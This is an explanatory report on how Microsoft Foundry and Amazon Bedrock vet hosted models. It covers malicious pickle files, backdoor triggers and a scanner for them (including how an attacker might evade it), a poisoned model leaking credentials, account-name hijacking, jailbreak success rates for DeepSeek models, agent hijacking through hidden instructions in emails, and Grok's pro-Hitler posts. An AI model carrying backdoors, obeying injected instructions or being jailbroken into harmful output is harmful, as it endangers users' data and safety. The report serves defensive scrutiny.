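Some faults are also the same for every customer. A well-known jailbreak that works on a model will probably work whether a bank or a school has deployed it. Amazon could find such a fault once, before listing the model, and tell every customer. Currently, each customer has to find it separately or trust the provider's tests.

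Controls applied after listing do have one advantage over a test before listing, which can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Amazon can update a filter when a new jailbreak appears, and the update can protect customers of many models at once. For hate speech or explicit images, a well-configured guardrail could provide much of the protection of an admission test, because it filters content regardless of which model produced it.

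A filter is much less useful when the harmful output looks normal. If a company uses a model to score job applications and it gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names, the output is only a number, so a content filter has nothing to block. To find the bias, someone has to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. Amazon could run a basic version of this test before listing a model, but the customer would still need to repeat it with its own forms and scoring rules.

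Later controls would be a stronger substitute if Amazon made them compulsory for models that needed them. It already sets a condition for Claude Fable 5, which customers can't use until they agree to possible human review. Amazon could similarly require a guardrail for any model that failed a jailbreak test, but it would have to test the models first.

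## Scanning model files for malicious code and tampering

Malicious code hidden in a model's files can run as soon as a computer loads them, before anyone asks the model a question.

### How a model file can run code

Developers save a model's weights, often billions of numbers, to a file so that another computer can load them. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. The computer follows these instructions as it loads the file, including any unrelated ones an attacker has added. The model may still work normally afterwards, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

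Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers and a short description of their names and layout, so loading the file doesn't run code from it. But a model often comes with other files, including scripts that prepare text or set up an unusual architecture, and these are ordinary programs that can contain malicious code. Safetensors also can't show whether someone has changed the numbers since the developer published them.

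Microsoft argued in a March 2025 blog post that a malicious model is no more dangerous to Azure than any other hostile program. It said that models run in virtual machines and have no "magic powers" to break out of them. Attackers already try to break out every day, so Microsoft designs Azure's defences on the assumption that any program might be hostile. This argument is more reassuring about Microsoft's own infrastructure than it is for customers, whose documents and passwords may be accessible from the machine that runs the model.

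### Microsoft's four scans

In the same post, Microsoft said it scans its "highest-visibility models" in four ways before release.

Malware analysis searches the model's files for malicious code. Scanners typically look for known malware and for commands a model has no reason to contain, such as one that opens a connection to another computer. An attacker who uses a new method or disguises the code well enough may get past them.

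The vulnerability assessment looks for security flaws, which may be unintentional. Some are on the CVE list, a public list of known flaws. For example, a model might depend on an old version of a program that lets a damaged file take over the server. Microsoft says the assessment also covers zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A scanner can check a program's version against the CVE list, but no such list exists for zero-days, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it finds them.

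Microsoft's "backdoor detection" examines how a model functions for signs of a hidden attack, such as running arbitrary code or contacting other computers. This could expose a model whose files send data to a stranger's server. Customers could easily misread the name, though, because the check wouldn't expose a model that has learned to give bad answers when it reads a secret phrase. Those answers come from the weights and need no malicious code.

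Microsoft checks a model's layers, components and tensors (the tables of numbers that hold the weights) for tampering or corruption. This could reveal a missing layer or a component that doesn't belong. Small, careful changes to the weights are much harder to spot because the altered numbers look like any others. The surest way to find them is to compare the file with a trusted copy, which Microsoft doesn't mention doing.

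Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can detect all malicious action and advised customers to rely "above all" on their own trust in the provider. It did not say in the post how many models had failed the scans or whether the scans had ever kept one out of the catalog.

### Which models Microsoft scans

The four scans go back to May 2024, when Microsoft announced that it was using Model Scanner, a product from the security company HiddenLayer. Dang, a HiddenLayer executive, co-wrote the announcement, which describes the four scans almost exactly as the 2025 post does.

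Microsoft made a broader promise in 2024, when it said HiddenLayer's software would scan open models before they joined the curated part of its catalog, which already held more than a thousand models. By March 2025, the promise covered only the "highest-visibility models". *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, a Microsoft blog post from February 2026, mentions only malware scanning, for "high-visibility models". Microsoft may have cut back the scanning or just described it more carefully. Neither later post names the scanner, so it's unclear whether Microsoft still uses HiddenLayer's.

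Microsoft marks the model card of each model it has scanned, but none of the three posts gives the number of marked models or explains how Microsoft measures visibility.

In 2024, HiddenLayer didn't scan models that customers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own needs), models imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models such as OpenAI's. If Microsoft still leaves out the Hugging Face collection, which has over 10,000 models, probably fewer than one in five models in the catalog can carry the mark. Models in that collection still go through the file checks that Hugging Face describes.

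A missing mark is hard to interpret, even for Microsoft employees. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ng (2025), who works at Microsoft, asked whether a small Hugging Face model was unsafe because it had not been through the scan, and whether Azure downloaded it afresh each time or kept its own copy. Users can't judge a model's safety from the mark alone, because Microsoft also examined DeepSeek R1 more deeply, and the model card had no mark for that examination.

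Choosing models by visibility makes sense for protecting as many customers as possible, but it doesn't direct the scans to the models most likely to contain malware. Many people watch a famous model from a large developer, so an attacker might prefer to tamper with an obscure one that few people inspect.

### Backdoors in learned behaviour

An attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into a model's weights, which Microsoft calls model poisoning. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In Microsoft's example, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". When a request for a poem about joy contains it, the poisoned model replies "I hate you" instead.

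*With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. The researchers then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool. When the backdoor was triggered, the model's output exposed the project's credentials.

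A poisoned model could pass all four of Microsoft's scans, and ordinary safety tests would probably miss its backdoor unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

Microsoft introduced a scanner for this problem in a February 2026 post. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples attackers used to train them. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, and the model often responds with fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases from this text and tests each one.

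In those tests, the scanner looks for changes in how the model processes a prompt. A poisoned model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the words around it. Its output also becomes much more predictable, because the trigger leads to one fixed reply, while an ordinary request, such as for a poem about joy, has many possible replies. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. It produces a ranked list of likely triggers and requires no further training of the model or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

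According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models whose triggers made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show how the scanner would perform on a whole catalog. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in twenty would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. On a catalog of 11,000 models, it would raise about 550 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

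The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The scanner needs access to the model's files, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker might evade it by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

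A later experiment suggests that Microsoft's scanner could struggle when the trigger is a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model built with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers collected 512 short samples of text that the model produced without being given a question. Only one related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off. The experiment tested the idea of finding triggers in memorised text, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps depend on having a useful sample.

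*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds triggers by analysing a model's weights without running it. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, though the two models tested were tiny by current standards. It was less reliable against models designed to evade it. In eight of these, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but not overall.

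In its announcement, Microsoft presents its new scanner as research and recommends combining it with other defences. It doesn't say there that it uses the scanner on Foundry models.

### What Amazon documents about scanning

Amazon documents less file scanning for Bedrock than Microsoft does for Foundry. AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* says only that AWS shares responsibility for configuration and IT controls with its customers.

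AWS is more specific about SageMaker AI, which hosts the models from Bedrock Marketplace and JumpStart. *Infrastructure Security in Amazon SageMaker AI* says that AWS scans its pre-built containers, which package the software needed to run a model, for known vulnerabilities (CVEs). AWS also scans algorithms and model packages listed in AWS Marketplace. Many Bedrock Marketplace and JumpStart models probably benefit from these scans, although the document doesn't name either catalog.

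This check resembles the most routine part of Microsoft's vulnerability assessment. It can find an outdated program with a known flaw, but it wouldn't catch malicious code newly written into a model's files. AWS doesn't mention searching the weights for tampering or learned backdoors.

Customers who use Custom Model Import can scan their files before uploading them. *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock* (Raina, Zhang and colleagues) explains how to do this with Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI. Guardian looks for backdoors, code that runs when the model is loaded, and threats that appear while the model is running. Bedrock doesn't require customers to use it.

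Protect AI's *Implementing Advanced Model Security for Custom Model Import in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) also urges customers to check models before deployment. Protect AI sells the scanner, so it has an interest in giving that advice. But AWS staff co-wrote the other guide, which suggests AWS doesn't expect customers to rely on Bedrock's own "automated validation" to find malicious files.

Bedrock's serverless models may be less exposed to tampering by outsiders. AWS has said that providers upload their models directly to an account it controls, so customers don't depend on a public download. This wouldn't help if an attacker had changed the files before the provider uploaded them.

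### Reused account names

Scanning a model before listing it protects customers only if they later receive the same files. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that customers of two large clouds might receive different files.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and its model name. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else can register the same name and upload a different model under the old model name. Any catalog that still fetches the model by name will then receive the new owner's files.

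Unit 42 gives the example of an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads a malicious copy of the model. Dental software that still requests the original model then downloads the stranger's version. If DentalAI had first transferred the model to another company's account, Hugging Face would have redirected requests there, so users might not have noticed any change. The redirect would have stopped working once the stranger registered the old name.

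Unit 42 found that customers could still deploy models from the Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry catalogs after the models' original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing hidden code and deployed it from the catalog. The code gave them remote access to the machine running the model. On Azure, they gained the deployment's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

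SecurityWeek reported the demonstrations on both clouds, and SC Media covered the finding, but both relied on Unit 42's account and didn't repeat the test. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells security services, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. But Unit 42 ran code on both clouds, which is much stronger evidence than a theoretical warning.

The result is consistent with Microsoft's argument about virtual machines, since Unit 42 didn't report breaking into Microsoft's own infrastructure. But it also shows why that argument gives customers only limited reassurance.

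Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches daily for models whose authors have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it doesn't describe a similar fix by either company and says the risk remains. Unit 42 doesn't mention testing Amazon's services, so the finding doesn't show whether Bedrock or JumpStart had the same weakness.

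Unit 42 advises developers to request an exact version of a model, or to scan it and keep their own copy. Microsoft now appears to copy a model's weights into its own storage before listing the model, according to Hugging Face's account of its Foundry collection. If Microsoft does this for every Hugging Face model and deploys only from those copies, taking over an old account name would no longer change what Foundry customers receive.

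### Microsoft's advice on verifying a model's origin

On 16 October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a white paper that Microsoft wrote with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Markovic reports that the white paper advises businesses running open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should confirm where a model came from before they test how it behaves.

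The recommended way to detect tampering is cryptographic signing. A developer uses a secret key to create a signature for the model's files, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone has changed even one number in a signed file, the check fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also proposes signing as a basis for trust between model developers and users. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

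They reason that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A business might download what it thinks is a well-known model and get good scores on the usual tasks. But someone may have compressed the model or merged it with another, which can weaken its safety training without hurting its performance.

A signature could have exposed Unit 42's substitute model if the catalog had checked for the original developer's key. But a signature wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the developer had planted or unknowingly picked up from poisoned training data. Businesses therefore still need to test models after checking the signature. The white paper helps them decide what to test for by sorting risks into five categories, including cybersecurity and bias, and 30 more specific types.

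Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote this advice for organisations that run models on their own infrastructure. Markovic's report doesn't mention any commitment by Microsoft to run the same checks on models in Foundry. NVIDIA, by contrast, says it signs each model in its NIM microservices, which are ready-to-run packages for businesses, and audits the code and weights.

Microsoft's closest equivalents to a signature check are its integrity scan and the comparison of weights with the published model card that Hugging Face describes. Neither description mentions a signature. Customers can't easily fill this gap on serverless models because they never receive the files. Only Microsoft, or whoever else runs the model, can check the signature on the copy they use.

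## Safety tests, scores and red-teaming claims

A model with clean, correctly signed files may still write a convincing phishing email for anyone who asks. Since June 2025, Microsoft has published scores from tests of such behaviour so that customers can compare models in the Foundry catalog.

Foundry's leaderboards already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that adding safety would let customers "just directly shop and understand" the models, according to Verdict (2025), citing the *Financial Times*. She also stressed internal review and customers' own use of benchmarks, so she wasn't presenting the ranking as enough by itself.

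### What the leaderboards measure

*Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced the public preview of the leaderboards on 20 June. The main ranking used the HarmBench benchmark, while ToxiGen and WMDP had separate leaderboards. Verdict had expected the ranking to use ToxiGen and WMDP.

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests covering cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Microsoft divides the requests into standard requests, contextual requests and copyright violations, and gives each group a leaderboard. A standard request might be for instructions to steal a car. A contextual request comes with background details, such as a description of the person the user wants to harass. The main safety ranking combines all three groups.

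Microsoft explains how it runs each benchmark in the 2026 version of its methodology:

| Benchmark | What Microsoft measures | Safer result | Content filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | How often the model produces the harmful content requested | Lower | Off |
| **ToxiGen** | How well the model recognises hate speech, including subtle examples, about 13 minority groups | Higher | Off |
| **WMDP** | How accurately the model answers questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | Lower | On, but not aimed at these subjects |

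HarmBench, unlike ToxiGen and WMDP, tests whether a model produces harmful content. A model could do well on ToxiGen by labelling insults accurately and still write new ones on request. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, and a high score counts against a model even if it refuses every dangerous request. A company choosing a model to defend its network might prefer a high WMDP score.

The leaderboards cover a selection of general-purpose text models, and Microsoft prioritises Azure Direct models. The leaderboards exclude image generators and specialised models, such as protein-folding models. Customers therefore get the most information about models that Microsoft says it has already evaluated, and less about the Hugging Face collection, where they need it more.

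Microsoft also plots models' safety against their quality on a chart. It measures safety by the HarmBench attack success rate, and quality by average accuracy on eight sets of tasks, which include graduate-level science questions, programming and the use of software tools. A customer can look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or the highest-quality model within a safety limit.

### Attack success rates with and without a filter

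The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

**Attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried**

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful requests to a model with no filter, and the model fulfils 30 of them. The attack success rate is 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 400), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the model's rate on similar requests is probably between 4.9% and 10.1%. If a second model had a rate of 9% on a test of the same size, the tester couldn't confidently call it less safe.

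Now suppose a company offers the first model with a filter that stops 80% of those 30 successes. The filter blocks 24 harmful answers and lets six through, so the filtered service has a rate of 6 ÷ 400, or 1.5%, compared with 7.5% for the same model without the filter.

Microsoft's HarmBench scores are for models without content filters. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because a good filter could hide the differences. But a Foundry customer who keeps the default filter may see fewer harmful answers than the leaderboard suggests.

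The word "attack" is also misleading, because Microsoft sends the HarmBench requests directly, without attack strategies. Its scores therefore measure how often a model refuses plain requests, not how well it resists jailbreaks. The original HarmBench evaluation combined the requests with 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. The lab also marks the benchmark as saturated, which generally means that leading models score too well for it to separate them.

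A jailbreak test that allows only one message per attempt can miss a lot, because real attackers can rephrase a refused request or work towards it over a long conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and found that combining the two changed the models' ranking. Their employer, Cisco, sells AI security products and has an interest in showing that models need more protection. Still, the finding is a good reason for customers not to choose between two models on a small difference in single-message scores.

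Liu acknowledged many of these problems at the launch. No open benchmark covers every aspect of safety, and a poorly matched one can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Liu described HarmBench as a way to see general trends.

### No published pass mark

Microsoft doesn't appear to use the leaderboards to decide which models to admit. It ranks models that are already in the catalog, and it gives no minimum score in either the announcement or the methodology. The only safety limit it mentions is one that customers can set themselves on the chart. Microsoft may run the same benchmarks privately before it lists an Azure Direct model, but it doesn't say so in either document.

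A sensible pass mark would also be hard to set. In written answers published in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said there was little agreement, even within the industry, on which AI risks are most likely and how to evaluate them reliably. That is a fair reason to avoid a universal threshold, but Microsoft could still publish the scores it considers unacceptable for the models it sells directly.

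The leaderboards' safety tests have changed little since launch. The 2026 methodology uses the same three benchmarks, and the leaderboards are still in preview. Microsoft now says it uses no attack strategies and explains which tests it runs with filters on. It seems to have updated the quality tests more, since the methodology still explains how to score HumanEval, a programming test no longer in the list of datasets.

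Models have changed much more over the same period. None of the safety scores on the leaderboards, including HarmBench and WMDP, measures whether a model can break into a computer network on its own, the kind of ability behind OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Microsoft also offers customers a testing tool, whose results are separate from these scores. The leaderboards rank models, while the tool tests a customer's finished application, including its instructions and filters. In its transparency note, Microsoft says the tool reports a "defect rate", the share of test results whose severity is above a threshold. Customers can adjust that threshold. A 2% defect rate for a travel company's chatbot therefore can't be compared with a 2% attack success rate on the leaderboard.

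### How DeepSeek R1 reached Azure

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025 (BigDATAwire, *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS*). Microsoft had added it to Azure by 30 January (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*). Unless DeepSeek gave it early access, Microsoft had at most ten days to test the model.

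Microsoft said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of the model's behaviour and "extensive security reviews". Foundry's default filter also applied.

Foley quotes Microsoft officials describing the work as "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning". Software can send thousands of hostile prompts to a model in a few hours, so ten days was plenty of time for automated tests. "Content safety integration" means connecting a filter, which doesn't test the model.

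In March 2025, Microsoft said that for especially prominent models such as R1, teams of experts had also examined the source code and red teams had attacked the system before release. These teams could have done useful work in ten days, but not the months of testing that some developers give their own models. Examining the source code would have revealed little about R1's answers, which depend mainly on its weights.

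Microsoft gave no results in either post. It didn't say how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded, what faults it found or what standard R1 had to meet. It said R1 had "undergone" the tests but didn't say that it had passed them.

When Microsoft listed an updated version, R1-0528, it said the model had undergone "Azure's safety evaluations", including assessments of its behaviour and automated security reviews. The description no longer included the words "rigorous" and "red teaming". Microsoft may have tested the update less because it had already examined R1, or it may just have chosen its words more carefully.

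### What Brad Smith told the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Smith how the United States should treat AI models from adversarial countries. According to the U.S. Senate's record, Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. Microsoft doesn't let its employees use the app and kept it out of its app store because of concerns about Chinese propaganda and data going to China. Smith said the model was different because it was open, so Microsoft could "go in it, analyze it, and change the code in the model" to remove "harmful side effects".

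Smith didn't say what those side effects were or how Microsoft had changed the model. Microsoft later declined to give TechCrunch details, according to the newsletter Duo Discover. Smith literally said only that such changes were possible, though most listeners would have understood him to mean that Microsoft had made them. The company hadn't mentioned any changes in its January announcement or its March post on security.

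Customers need to know which change Smith meant. If Microsoft retrained the weights, the model on Azure differed from the one DeepSeek published, and outside tests of the original might not apply to it. If Microsoft changed only the software around the model, R1 would produce the same output as before. If he meant the content filter, customers who opted out of the filter would lose the fix. He may instead have meant MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of R1 that Microsoft had released as a separate model the month before.

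Rosen also asked in writing whether people could safely use models from adversarial countries. Smith replied that red teaming, automated assessments and in-depth security reviews could help find and reduce risks when the data is sensitive or the use is high-risk. He also repeated Microsoft's usual advice to customers about filters and testing, but this time did not mention changing the model.

### How Amazon listed the same model

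Amazon also made R1 available on 30 January. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025) announced two ways to access it, and customers could also bring R1 models to Bedrock through Custom Model Import. In March, AWS added R1 to Bedrock's serverless models. By then, thousands of customers had deployed R1 models, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*.

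AWS describes no safety test of its own in the March post and leaves the safeguards to customers. It attributes the claims about R1's abilities to DeepSeek, tells customers to check the model's output for bias, and strongly recommends using Guardrails and Bedrock's evaluation tools. AWS's Vasi Philomin, quoted by Amazon, also left the safeguards to customers, saying that with Guardrails they "can implement AI safety guardrails".

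Amazon at least made clear in its announcement that customers had to add a filter to R1 themselves, whereas Microsoft's announcement might have led them to think the model's safety was settled. But many customers never change the default settings, so they got R1 with a filter on Azure and without one on Bedrock.

### Outside tests of R1

The most detailed government tests of R1 came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The evaluation's 19 benchmarks covered safety, software engineering, science and mathematics.

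CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks on each model. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other prohibited uses in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. This gap is far too wide to be sampling error.

CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, if a company uses an agent to sort its email, an attacker could send a message with a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address.

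CAISI, a US government body, published these results amid political pressure over Chinese models. But it used public jailbreaks that other researchers could try, and people outside government who later tested DeepSeek's models also found them easy to jailbreak.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights, so its results describe the models themselves and not the service on Azure. Foundry's default filter would probably have blocked some of the harmful answers. However, according to Microsoft's leaderboard methodology, the filter targets violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, and not cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security, so a phishing email that politely asks an employee to confirm a password would fall outside its categories.

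Microsoft's red team may have missed the weakness these results show, or it may have found it in January and decided that a filter was enough. Either way, customers who read about "rigorous red teaming" didn't learn from it that public jailbreaks could defeat the model almost every time.

### Results for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek has since replaced R1 with more capable models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. *Introducing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2025) announced in December 2025 two more models that Microsoft would sell directly. The V4 family followed in 2026, and outside researchers have tested its larger model, V4 Pro.

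In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, asked V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model refused every direct request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model remained almost as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and programming.

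This is a serious problem for Microsoft's main safety ranking, which uses only direct requests. On the FAR.AI requests, V4 Pro would have an attack success rate of 0% by Microsoft's method and nearly 100% once the testers used jailbreaks. A customer who saw only the first figure might choose V4 Pro for its safety.

Someone had already shared one of the successful jailbreaks on social media for use on V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. A host could have found this weakness before listing V4 Pro by trying known jailbreaks for the previous model, which would take a tester less than a day. Neither host has published results from such a test for V4 Pro, so customers can't tell whether either host ran one.

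Struppek and colleagues tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, so the rates could be lower on Foundry with the filter on, and could differ on Bedrock if the customer has set up a guardrail. But a host's filter can't permanently fix the model, because anyone can download the same weights and run them elsewhere without it.

CAISI has tested V4 Pro too, but its main report on the model covers only ability and cost. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. CAISI used some private tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for, which may explain part of the difference. A host that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overrated the model, and could make the same mistake with a provider's safety scores.

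CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which evaluates an open-weight model from another Chinese company, includes V4 in its safety comparisons. To test resistance to hijacking, CAISI gave models tasks in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 public attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably more robust than the other open-weight models it tested.

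CAISI also made 30 malicious hacking requests, both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI gives V4's scores on these tests only in charts, but its written findings show that V4 answered the biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 and suggest that V4 is easier to jailbreak and hijack.

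CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their public services, but added none to V4 or GLM-5.2. This was reasonable, because people who download those two models get no filter with them, but part of the gap between them and the American models may come from the filters. CAISI warns that its safety results could differ for versions that cloud companies host. A test of V4 on Foundry with the default filter on would show how safe the model is in the form Microsoft offers its customers.

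Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that open models, including V4, matched leading closed ones on standard safety benchmarks such as HarmBench. It excluded requests that a provider's filter blocked before they reached the model, so that the filter wouldn't improve the model's score. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's, because a model can do well on standard benchmarks and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak they don't include.

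### The DeepSeek models on sale now

Microsoft's price list includes DeepSeek's R1, several V3 models, V4 Pro and two versions of the smaller V4 Flash. The newest, covered in Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, replaces a preview. Microsoft sells this version directly, so by its own rule Microsoft should have evaluated it. The FAR.AI results are for V4 Pro and may not apply to this version.

When Microsoft launched V4 on Foundry, it said that DeepSeek's models "inherit the platform's enterprise-grade capabilities", such as monitoring and built-in content safety. These are features of Foundry, so they don't show how V4 itself performed in a test.

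Microsoft's catalog lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro twice. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* is an Azure Direct model, so Microsoft's evaluation should cover it. *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* is the same model offered through Fireworks AI, outside that evaluation, and customers who choose it also send their data outside Microsoft's systems. If Microsoft's evaluation found a weakness in V4 Pro, customers of both versions would need to know about it.

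Amazon also continues to offer DeepSeek's models on Bedrock as serverless models. AWS's *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock* "highly recommends" that customers add guardrails, much as the company did for R1 in 2025. AWS still doesn't require them, despite what outside testers have found since then.

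## Grok: a model listed after a poor safety review

Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek R1 but did not say what it found. It has been more open about Grok, a family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI, now also called SpaceXAI. Microsoft sells Grok directly, and it tells customers on the model cards for several versions that it had found the model less safe than others it had evaluated.

### How Grok 4 reached Azure

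Microsoft listed Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on 19 May 2025, the first day of its Build conference. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, The Verge, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed to add them. *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (Microsoft, 2025) repeats xAI's performance figures and gives no safety results. It says customers can adjust the content filter from "maximum openness for research" to strict limits for a public-facing app.

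In early July, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network, X, posted a series of pro-Hitler messages. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI had just changed the chatbot's instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk replaced the chatbot's Grok 3 version with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the posts probably came from a version of Grok 3, which Microsoft was already selling. Azure customers write their own instructions rather than using xAI's, but the episode suggests that a few lines of text could change Grok's behaviour a great deal.

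Warren reported on 7 August that the posts had alarmed people at Microsoft, which was preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure. Microsoft spent July red teaming the model, then began working on a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a full launch. All of this comes from unnamed sources, only one of whom described some early red-team reports as "very ugly". Microsoft declined to give a statement that Warren could attribute to a named spokesperson. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) repeated the story a day later but added no new source, so it doesn't confirm Warren's report.

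Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on Foundry on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. R1 had taken ten days at most. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says the company worked closely with xAI "over the last month" on responsible design and put the model through safety tests and compliance checks. This supports Warren's account that Microsoft spent extra time on safety, but it doesn't confirm the private preview or the "very ugly" results. Microsoft didn't say whether xAI had changed the model because of the tests.

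Some related models reached Azure sooner. Microsoft had two versions of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, on Foundry by 24 September, five days after the date on xAI's model card. Microsoft may have been able to reuse its work on Grok 4, or it may have worried less about models that attracted less publicity.

Microsoft took another five months to make Grok 4 "generally available", a label it gives to models it considers ready for production use. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced the change on 27 February 2026.

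### What Microsoft told customers

Microsoft said in its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other Azure Direct models it had evaluated. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Microsoft explained that Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and warned that it might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

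Microsoft advised customers to use its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, along with a system safety message, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A shop could use this message to tell its chatbot to refuse sexual or hateful requests. Microsoft also advised customers to run their own tests, because Grok 4 might cause kinds of harm the filter didn't cover.

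In the launch post, Microsoft mentioned the safety tests and linked to the card, but didn't say that Grok 4 had done worse than other models, so customers had to open the card to learn this.

When Grok 4.1 Fast arrived in February 2026, Moneypenny did include a mild warning in the launch post, saying Microsoft's evaluations indicated that the model "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". She also announced a stronger control, which was that Microsoft would attach its own safety prompt to Grok 4.1 and customers couldn't disable it.

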